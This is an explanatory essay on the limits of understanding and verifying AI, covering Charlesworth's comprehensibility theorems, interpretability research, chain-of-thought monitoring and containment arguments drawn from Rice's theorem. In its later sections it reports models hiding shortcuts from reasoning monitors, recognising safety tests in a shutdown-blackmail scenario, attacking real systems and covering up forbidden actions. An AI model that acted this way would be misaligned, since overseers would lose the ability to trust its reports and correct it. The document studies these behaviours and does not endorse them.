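In outline, if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliable a program S is, then A can also correctly deduce that S is less capable than A at solving halting problems. The terms have exact definitions.

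An agent is any function that takes whole numbers to whole numbers. Each question and answer has a code number, so the function can represent the answers of a person, a computer or a committee. The agent gets no outside help, and only its first answer to a question counts.

S is a program that receives the text of another program P and outputs "P halts", "P does not halt", or nothing. Its answers may be wrong.

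The agent must write its proofs in an adequate formal system. Such a system contains Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and never proves a false statement of arithmetic. Its axioms also include a particular set of true formulas about programs, which are necessary to prove the theorem.

Correct deduction has four parts:

1. For every program P, A can prove either that S makes no false statement about P or that it makes one.
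2. For every P, A can prove what S outputs, whenever such a proof exists.
3. A can prove that S only ever outputs answers of the right kind.
4. A can combine these results with the extra axioms in up to three further steps of the simplest kind, from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y".

The conclusion is that for at least one program P, A can prove the right answer about P and can also prove that S does not give it.

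### A program that S cannot get right

Charlesworth finds this P by modifying S. He turns S into a subroutine named Check, which returns "true" where S would output "halts", returns "false" where S would output "does not halt", and runs forever where S would output no answer. He then writes a short program, CheckMate, that calls Check on CheckMate's own text. CheckMate goes into an endless loop if the result is "true" and stops if it is "false".

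| S's answer about CheckMate | What CheckMate does | S is |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Runs forever | Wrong |
| "Does not halt" | Stops | Wrong |
| None | Runs forever, waiting for Check | Silent |

S is never right about CheckMate. To beat S, A also has to work out which row of the table applies, and the four abilities make this possible.

Suppose S runs whatever program it receives and outputs "halts" once that program stops. S never makes a false statement, and A can prove this. That rules out the first two rows, so S gives no answer and CheckMate runs forever. A has solved a halting problem that S can't solve. S fails because it runs CheckMate, which begins by running CheckMate, and so on.

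Now suppose S does answer and is wrong. A can use the first ability to prove that S is wrong and the second to prove what S's answer is. The opposite answer must be correct.

Charlesworth points out that this argument isn't yet a proof. If A stands for all humans, the argument's last step is to conclude that people can make these deductions because the reader has just made them, and "what people can correctly prove" has no exact definition. Reasoning loosely about it can lead to contradictions, as with the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If that sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, and then it would be true. So it must be true, but this reasoning looks like a human proof of it, which would make it false.

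The rigorous version therefore treats proofs as formal objects with code numbers. Write S′ for the formal counterpart of CheckMate. Let D(S) mean that S gives only answers of the right kind, C(S, S′) that any answer S gives about S′ is true, B(S, S′) that any answer S gives about S′ is false, and H(S′) that S′ halts. The extra axioms include, for every S,

D(S) → B(S, S′)

D(S) → [C(S, S′) → ¬H(S′)]

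where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Both are true because of how S′ works. Suppose A has proved D(S) and C(S, S′), as it can for the program that merely runs its input. One step from the first axiom gives B(S, S′), and two steps from the second give ¬H(S′), that S′ never halts. If A has proved that C(S, S′) is false instead, similar axioms turn S's wrong answer into the right one. No step depends on what a human reader can see.

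### Fallible agents and the older arguments from Gödel

Philosophers and mathematicians had tried for decades to draw conclusions about minds from the logician Kurt Gödel's work. His second incompleteness theorem applies to formal systems that contain Peano arithmetic and have axioms a computer can list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove its own consistency. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from such results that human mathematical understanding cannot be computation, because mathematicians can see that the unprovable statement is true.

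This argument assumes that mathematicians reason with perfect consistency, but people don't. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody found the flaw in it until 1890, and in the meantime it helped get him elected to the Royal Society. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) quotes the logician Martin Davis, who lists eminent logicians whose proposed systems turned out to be inconsistent, including Frege, Church and Quine.

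If a person contradicts themselves even once, the argument fails, because a standard formal system that contains a contradiction proves every statement. Suppose someone asserts that 91 is prime, then notices that it is 7 × 13 and asserts that it is not prime. The first assertion implies that 91 is prime or 4 is prime. Combined with the second, this implies that 4 is prime. A person who made this mistake would not start believing that 4 is prime, so people do not reason in the way the argument requires.

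Charlesworth avoids the problem by separating the agent from the formal system. The rules of chess don't allow two pieces on one square, but a player can still try to put them there. In the same way, the formal system proves no false statement of arithmetic, but an agent can submit a faulty proof, which doesn't count. An agent that makes one mistake need not make others.

S need not be reliable either. Turing's 1936 proof that no program solves every halting problem assumes a program that is always right and derives a contradiction, but CheckMate defeats S even if fewer than 1 per cent of S's answers are right.

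The theorem assumes that A gets the required deductions about the program S right, though all of A's other proofs can be wrong. This is still a demanding assumption, because for some programs there are infinitely many such deductions.

### Knuth's criterion and self-understanding

If S gives the same answers as A to every halting problem, A cannot do better than S on any of them, so by the theorem A cannot correctly deduce the required facts about S. In particular, no agent can make all these deductions about an exact simulation of itself.

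Charlesworth connects this to understanding through Knuth's criterion that a person really understands something only after teaching it to a computer by expressing it as an algorithm. Charlesworth's version, which he calls Knuth's Thesis, is that full understanding of anything in the physical world requires, among other things, an accurate simulation of it that one can make deductions about.

Complete self-understanding of this deductive kind is therefore impossible, for an AI system as much as for a person. If no program can accurately simulate an agent, the agent can't fully understand itself, by Knuth's Thesis alone. If such a program exists, the agent can't make the required deductions about it, by the theorem. Charlesworth took no position on Knuth's Thesis in 2014, but in 2019 he built his main argument on the criterion.

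Knuth's criterion is reasonable for a subject like long division, where writing the program exposes every gap in a person's knowledge, but it is much less plausible as a requirement for all understanding. Biologists understood a good deal about how the heart pumps blood before anyone could simulate a heart. Charlesworth's version also requires more than Knuth's wording does. Someone who writes a correct program has expressed the matter as an algorithm, even if they cannot prove how the program behaves on every input.

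Charlesworth notes that training a network doesn't satisfy the criterion. People often train a model because they can't say how they do a task themselves, such as recognising what is in a photograph. If the model succeeds, a computer can do the task, but nobody has expressed in an algorithm how people do it.

### Gödel's 1951 conjecture and the COAT Theorem

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. In a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he proposed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human proof could settle, or both. He believed the first but left the choice open, and the lecture appeared in print only after his death.

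He treats human mathematical reasoning as a consistent formal system. If no computer can list the system's axioms, no machine matches the mind. If a computer can list them, people can never prove that the system is consistent, even though it is. His argument therefore shares the older weakness of assuming that people never contradict themselves. It also assumes that they reason about arithmetic only by formal rules.

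Charlesworth replaced the conjecture with a theorem that needs neither assumption. He named it COAT, for "Computationalism-impossible Or 'Absolute' Truth". For any agent A, at least one of the following holds:

1. No program can accurately simulate A's answers.
2. There is a specific halting problem for which A does not give the true answer.

The proof is that if both were false, some program would give the same answers as A, and A would be right about every halting problem. That program would then solve every halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. Given a program that simulates A, one can also mechanically construct a problem that A gets wrong or leaves unanswered, using the same trick as CheckMate.

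The theorem depends on how the question is asked. Charlesworth first considers giving A one statement at a time and asking whether it is true. An agent that always answers "true" would be right about every true statement, and a very simple program could simulate it, so the theorem would fail. He therefore makes the agent choose between "this program halts" and "this program does not halt", one of which is always false.

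The theorem covers any agent, including a rock, which gives no answers and so satisfies the second alternative. It also covers any finite group of people. The group could include every computer scientist and neuroscientist alive, along with computers to do the tedious parts. Charlesworth concludes that no such group could master an understanding of an AI system that accurately simulated the group's own collective thinking. Progress in programming languages or software engineering would not change this.

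For real people, it is easy to tell which of the two alternatives is true. A person who lives for a limited time can read and answer only a limited number of questions, so a long enough table could reproduce all the answers, which makes the first alternative false. The second is then true simply because some programs are too long for the person to read. The table would simulate the person perfectly but explain nothing, much like the lookup table in Worden's multiplication example. The COAT Theorem adds that one of the problems the person fails is about a program that simulates that same person.

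A person can also have this blind spot for a problem that contains no idea too deep for them. Suppose a program contains a perfect simulation of Alice, works out what she will answer when asked whether the program halts, and does the opposite. If Alice answers "halts", the program runs forever. Bob can look at her answer, say the opposite and be right. Alice could do the same a minute later, but only her first answer counts.

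A group that can't answer the question about itself might be able to answer it after one more person joins, but the enlarged group would have a question about itself that it couldn't answer. The theorem's claim about groups therefore doesn't identify a single question that every group must fail to answer.

### How far the result reaches

Charlesworth acknowledges that the Comprehensibility Theorem appears limited in scope, since it restricts only an agent's deductive comprehension of itself. He compares it with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which in 1931 seemed to concern only odd self-referential statements in formal systems. Logicians later found ordinary mathematical questions that the standard axioms cannot settle, such as whether there is an infinite set larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Rice's theorem similarly extended Turing's result to a huge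 variety of questions about programs. Nobody has yet extended Charlesworth's theorem in this way, so the comparison expresses a hope for broader results but isn't evidence for them.

The definition of correct deduction is also very strict. A program that outputs "halts" whatever it receives is easy to understand, yet no agent can make the required deductions about it using proofs a computer can check. The program is wrong about P exactly when P runs forever, so an agent that could prove, for every P, whether the program is wrong could settle every halting problem. A computer could then do the same by searching through the proofs, which is impossible because no computer can solve every halting problem.

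Charlesworth says that the requirement could be much weaker, and his proof uses it only for CheckMate. Under the weaker requirement, the trivial program causes no difficulty, since it classifies its CheckMate as halting, though that CheckMate runs forever. An agent still can't make the corresponding deductions about an exact simulation of itself. This version is more convincing, but it also shows that the agent is missing only the answer to one question that somebody designed to defeat it.

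Engineers mostly rely on another kind of understanding, such as knowing what causes a system to fail, or that it is right 98 per cent of the time on cases like those it will meet. The theorem does not limit such partial, statistical or causal knowledge. An online essay, *Paradigms for computation*, makes the related complaint that 20th-century logic as a whole dealt with programs that must always be correct, whereas a learning system usually works and sometimes fails. Charlesworth allows his agents to fail any number of times, which answers part of this complaint. But his conclusion still depends on a single failure, and an engineer learns little from one failure of a system that people expect to fail occasionally.

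The theorem also does not rank programs by size or difficulty. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is tiny, yet for centuries nobody could prove whether it would halt. An operating system doesn't answer halting problems, and neither does a chatbot unless someone adds a procedure that converts its output into "halts" or "does not halt". The theorem therefore can't show that humanlike intelligence is harder to comprehend than large conventional software.

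The theorem also doesn't show that people can't comprehend a system more capable than they are. S lacks A's capability if it loses to A even once, so S could still beat A on a million other problems. For example, a program could settle conjectures far beyond any mathematician but give an answer only when a small, well-understood proof checker has accepted a proof. People who trust the checker's axioms could prove that the program never gives a false answer, even if they couldn't follow how it found any of its proofs. The theorem would then guarantee only that they beat the program on CheckMate. This is encouraging for verification, at least where a system's answers come with proofs.

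Yampolskiy draws two conclusions from the theorem that do not follow. He cites it to support the claim that people could not completely understand some AI decisions, and he adds that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. The theorem concerns an agent and its equal at halting problems, and does not cover a human reading an explanation of a mortgage decision. An agent that can't make every deduction about itself may still explain many of its decisions accurately, as a shop owner can explain a price without knowing how the brain works.

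Few researchers have replied to Charlesworth in print, although ACM Computing Reviews included his 2014 and 2016 articles in its yearly lists of notable publications. Detailed criticism of his definitions is hard to find, and Yampolskiy cited the theorem again in 2020 without examining them. The nearest recent result is in Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which shows that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible under strict definitions.

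Someone can reject every argument from halting problems and still doubt that people will comprehend advanced AI. *Paradigms for computation*, for example, takes the view that the old theorems have little bearing on modern AI, but is still pessimistic about understanding trained networks, because training might find computations that work for reasons nobody can state briefly, or that depend on mathematics centuries ahead of ours. A commenter on the essay was less pessimistic and warned against inferring too much from the failure of one way of thinking about computation.

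## How much has been understood inside trained networks

To test whether people can explain what training produces, researchers can analyze the internal parts of trained networks. They have done this almost completely for a few tiny networks and partially for large language models. They usually know at least the outline of the training method from the start, so their results differ mainly in how well they can say what the parts do, predict what the network will do in untried cases, and explain why it gave a particular output.

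### A small network that adds by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 makes 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network had one layer with 512 neurons. It eventually got nearly all the other sums right too, and the researchers worked out from its weights how it did so.

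The network represents each number as a rotation. At what the paper calls frequency 14, the number a becomes a rotation of 14 × a steps, where a step is 1/113 of a full turn. Full turns make no difference, so 100 becomes 1,400 steps, or twelve full turns and 44 steps, which is the same as 44 steps. Likewise, 50 becomes 700 steps, or six full turns and 22 steps, which is the same as 22 steps. Adding the two rotations gives 66 steps.

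The network represents each rotation by its cosine and sine and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With x = 44 steps (140.2°) and y = 22 steps (70.1°), this gives about −0.86, the cosine of 66 steps. A similar formula gives the sine.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the gap between those 66 steps and the answer's own rotation. For 37 the rotation is 518 steps, or four full turns and 66 steps, so the gap is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible. But 45 comes to 65 steps and scores 0.998, which is almost as good. The network separates such near ties by doing the same at four more frequencies and adding up the scores:

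| Frequency | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

These totals count every frequency equally, while the real network weights some more heavily. Since 113 is prime, no wrong answer can score 1 at any frequency.

The best evidence for this account comes from ablation, switching off part of a network to see what changes. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. Removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas they had worked out, and the network made no additional mistakes. The formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well.

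People understand this network about as well as any trained network. They know what most of its parts do and can explain any answer it gives. But nobody needs the explanation to check the network, because a computer can try all 12,769 sums.

The explanation revealed progress that test scores had missed. For about 10,000 rounds of training, the network did badly on sums it hadn't seen, then improved abruptly. The researchers measured how well the network would have done at each stage using only the five frequencies, and found that the mechanism had begun to form after about 1,400 rounds. But they could take this measurement only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used.

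Networks trained to multiply on the same kind of clock at first looked much messier, apparently using every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts each number into an exponent and adds the exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. A network can therefore look unreadable just because researchers are analyzing it with the wrong method.

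A correct explanation of one network may not apply to another. Researchers have found two kinds of network, known as clocks and pizzas, that both do modular addition but whose neurons work differently in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same algorithm in both, but only at a more abstract level.

### Features and circuits in language models

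Researchers rarely know in advance what calculation to look for in a language model. They first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, in which the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread".

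Researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity, which they call features. To find them, they train a second network to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. They then look at which texts activate an entry, label it, and test the label by turning the entry up or down and watching the model's output. Anthropic did this in 2024 for its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

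A circuit is a group of features or neurons whose connections produce a particular behaviour. To trace one, researchers run the model on a single prompt and work backwards from the answer, calculating how much each active feature contributed to the next. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic researchers used tracing in 2025 to find that Claude chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line leading up to it. They also found that Claude declines by default to answer when it lacks enough information, unless a signal for familiar subjects suppresses the refusal. When they switched that signal on for an unfamiliar subject, Claude made up an answer.

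Tracing a model's computation on a prompt gives good evidence of why it produced a particular output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out two gaps in this method. Tracing doesn't fully explain why a model attends to some earlier words and not others, and it gives clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. It therefore provides much weaker evidence of what the model will do with a prompt nobody has traced.

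The dictionaries had problems too. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams got different dictionaries for the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried making the network itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so a person could follow them.

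The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the role of every part is known. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value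 to the end of the quoted text, where it determines the closing mark.

In a harder test, researchers used another circuit to predict mistakes that nobody had seen. The network determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore expected the network to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also got the network to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made the long-list mistake.

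The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 minor components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examined weights one at a time and could explain up to 20 to 30 per cent of the most influential nonzero weights in sparse networks, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in ordinary ones.

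Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, sparser networks are easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger sparse networks do better at both, but nobody has kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times that many weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists keeping larger sparse networks readable as a challenge.

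Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will probably never match the best models. They suggest training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two, and limiting the sparse network to one important subject, such as deception. The result could support a safety case. So far they have tried this only on small models. In one experiment, changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary network much more likely to choose the other mark.

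### A second look at single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argued that researchers may not have needed feature dictionaries. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers, including Cammarata, took as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron simply detects V-shapes (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). It also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

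Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (A neuron can be positive or negative, and each direction is a pole.) An earlier project of his at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't comparable. The earlier one was for GPT-2 XL, an older model for which Hindustan Times puts Cammarata's new figure at about 70 per cent of a sample of 500. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that some of the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent may come from a looser idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata concedes that the numbers depend on where one sets the thresholds.

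*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested such descriptions more directly. AI agents experimented on neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with what the descriptions predicted, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

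The jobs of many neurons are now fairly clear. But predicting when a neuron will fire is easier than predicting what the whole model will do, and random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues describe mainly strong activity. They justify this by showing that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert blocks increased its average error in predicting text by only 2.9 per cent. However, a small change in the average can hide a large change in rare behaviour, which may be what matters when checking a model before use.

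A neuron's effect can also be clearer than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that contributes the word "John" both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The researchers found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Facts are spread across more neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

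### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

An explanation can look convincing, and even hold up when parts of the system are removed to test it, without describing how the system works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that has about 3,500 transistors and a design that engineers know completely. They simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record every transistor at every moment.

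"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip that ran three video games. One test removed a single transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. Some removals stopped only one game, because that game needed a general operation, such as part of an addition, that the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to call any of these a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of some transistors was also closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the chip has no part for brightness. The methods found real patterns, but nobody could have reconstructed the chip's design from those patterns.

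Someone who switches off a neuron and sees a model stop lying could make the same mistake, since the neuron might do something that lying and many other behaviours require. The modular addition and bracket results are more convincing because they give an algorithm, with numbers, that could easily have been wrong. Running the same method on a network with random weights also helps. If it produces equally neat explanations there, we can learn little from them about what training produced.

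### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it. However, a model produces this text in the same way as the rest of its output, so the text may not describe the calculation behind the answer. According to Inc. Russia's account of Anthropic's circuit tracing, for example, Claude does arithmetic by working out an approximate and an exact result in parallel, but describes a different method.

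Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

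Models can also leave things out of what they write when no such accident has occurred. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about a possible test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the model's internal activity contained signs of recognising the test. These signs appeared more than 5 per cent of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned a test in most of the evaluations.

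Anthropic found the signs with a pair of networks. One turns the model's internal activity into a sentence, and the other reconstructs the activity from that sentence. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. A close reconstruction shows that the sentence carries information about the activity, but parts of the sentence may still be false, so researchers need to check these translations separately.

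Written reasoning is still worth reading because models sometimes write down what they are about to do, but it is becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

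### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In a December 2026 update written by Lindsey, the team announced that it now prioritises research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving. The company also had incidents to investigate, including cases where models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

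Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his thinking was influenced in part by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Answering questions like that doesn't require a complete explanation of the model.

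Cammarata still defends the aim of understanding a whole network. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where each placed piece limits where the others can go, so understanding all of it may be easier than understanding only the part that matters most. A researcher who looks only for "deception" might miss the smaller mechanisms that produce it. Cammarata says it is highly speculative that this approach might be most of what is needed. His former collaborator Chris Olah, of Anthropic, has been more doubtful. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

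Nanda doubts that there would be a guarantee even if nearly all neurons had simple jobs. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. If 3 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons remained unexplained, that would leave more than 9,000, and the circuit that closes quotation marks needed only two. A complete explanation could in principle rule out a dangerous behaviour, but one that is 97 per cent complete can't do so without further argument about the rest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's work, the blogger testingthewaters recalls that one of the field's original hopes was to anticipate problems before they appear in use.

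Researchers who only partly understand a network can still find things that ordinary tests miss. Developers sometimes train a model further to remove dangerous knowledge, then check the result with exam questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models trained this way to remove cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested lowered the exam scores but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

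## What undecidability does and does not rule out

Researchers who can explain most of a network may still miss the part that matters, so they would benefit from a program that could determine whether any given AI system will ever do something forbidden. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof in 1953 that nobody can write such a program. Several authors have since used his theorem and similar results to argue that people can't verify, contain or fully trust advanced AI, but most of these conclusions go beyond what the theorems prove.

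### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of programs' behaviour, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is one example. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

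Take the property "never issues a forbidden command", where the command might open a valve in a chemical plant. Suppose someone had a checker that was right about this for every program. It would also solve the halting problem:

1. Choose any program P and any input x. The aim is to find out whether P ever stops on x.
2. Write a new program Q that first runs P on x, blocking any command P tries to issue. If P stops, Q then issues the forbidden command.
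3. Q issues the command if P stops on x, and never does if P runs forever.
4. Give the text of Q to the checker. Its answer about Q reveals whether P stops.

Nobody has to run Q. The checker can't exist because no algorithm solves the halting problem. The proof also works for other properties. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, Q runs P and then imitates a program that has it, and vice versa.

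Suppose program P searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and program Q does harm if and only if P finds one. Q is harmless because the theorem is true, but a checker that reliably classified Q as harmless in 1990 would have had to settle the theorem before Wiles did.

Alfonseca and colleagues use almost the same construction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), with a program that runs another program and then harms humans. They assume that a superintelligent system might run any program at all, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

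### All programs and one program

Yampolskiy, who also thinks that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes that this proof covers only arbitrary programs. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

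For a single program, the question is decidable, because one of two simple algorithms, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which one.

Undecidability does imply, however, that for any fixed set of axioms that proves nothing false, some individual safe programs have no safety proof. If every safe program had a proof from those axioms, a computer could run a program and search through all possible proofs at the same time. It would eventually either see the forbidden command or find a safety proof, so it could decide every case, which is impossible. But this gives no reason to think that a program written for a purpose is one of those without a proof, and a designer who can't find a proof can often change the program until there is one.

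Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent system might run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would now mean giving up a useful ability, since AI agents routinely write and run their own code. A better reply is that a system can run any program and still have a provable limit on what it does. In the proof of Rice's theorem, Q first runs an arbitrary program P with P's commands blocked. A program that did only this would never issue the forbidden command, whatever P was, and proving this would take one line.

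The limit has to apply to something a program can recognise and block, such as a command to a valve. Alfonseca and colleagues represent harm to humans as a single instruction, HarmHumans(), but real harm has no such label. CSER warns that a system that is predictable in principle may still have consequences that nobody foresees.

### Who checks the checker

Another argument for unverifiability doesn't depend on undecidability. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that anything that checks a proof or a program can make mistakes, whether it is a person, the whole community of mathematicians, a piece of software or a superintelligent AI. Each verifier therefore needs another to check it, and that one needs checking too. A verifier can't end this chain by checking itself, because an error could make it report that it is correct. In practice the chain usually ends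 with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify.

More checking raises the probability that a result is correct, but never to 100 per cent. Yampolskiy extends this to AI, arguing that AI is unverifiable because an AI system can serve as a verifier and verifiers are unverifiable.

A pocket calculator is also unverifiable in this sense, so the regress is not specific to AI. Yampolskiy also accepts that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The amount of checking needed for a given level of assurance depends heavily on whether the checkers fail independently. If each of three checkers misses one error in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss about one in a million. If they share a bug, the second and third add very little.

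Checking the checkers can also get easier at each step, because a checker may be much smaller than the thing it checks, as Lean's kernel was.

Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less people can predict, control or verify it. He quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal verification, who said that nobody can verify the safety of a system built to have truly unexpected behaviour. But an unpredictable system can still be predictable in some respects. The moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, were hard to foresee but always legal.

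### The trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. Highly expressive here means able to carry out any computation that a general programming language can express. A checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if the time it needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem. It is easy to describe checkers that have two of these properties:

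| Property given up | A checker with the other two |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Certifies everything |
| Completeness | Certifies a system only if it quickly finds a proof |
| Tractability | Goes through every state of a finite system |

Gumbau Mezquita's argument that no checker has all three has two cases. If a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem applies. If everything is finite, a checker can go through all the states of one fixed system, but for some specifications this is PSPACE-hard, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast general solution. For example, chess is decidable because it is finite, but it has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

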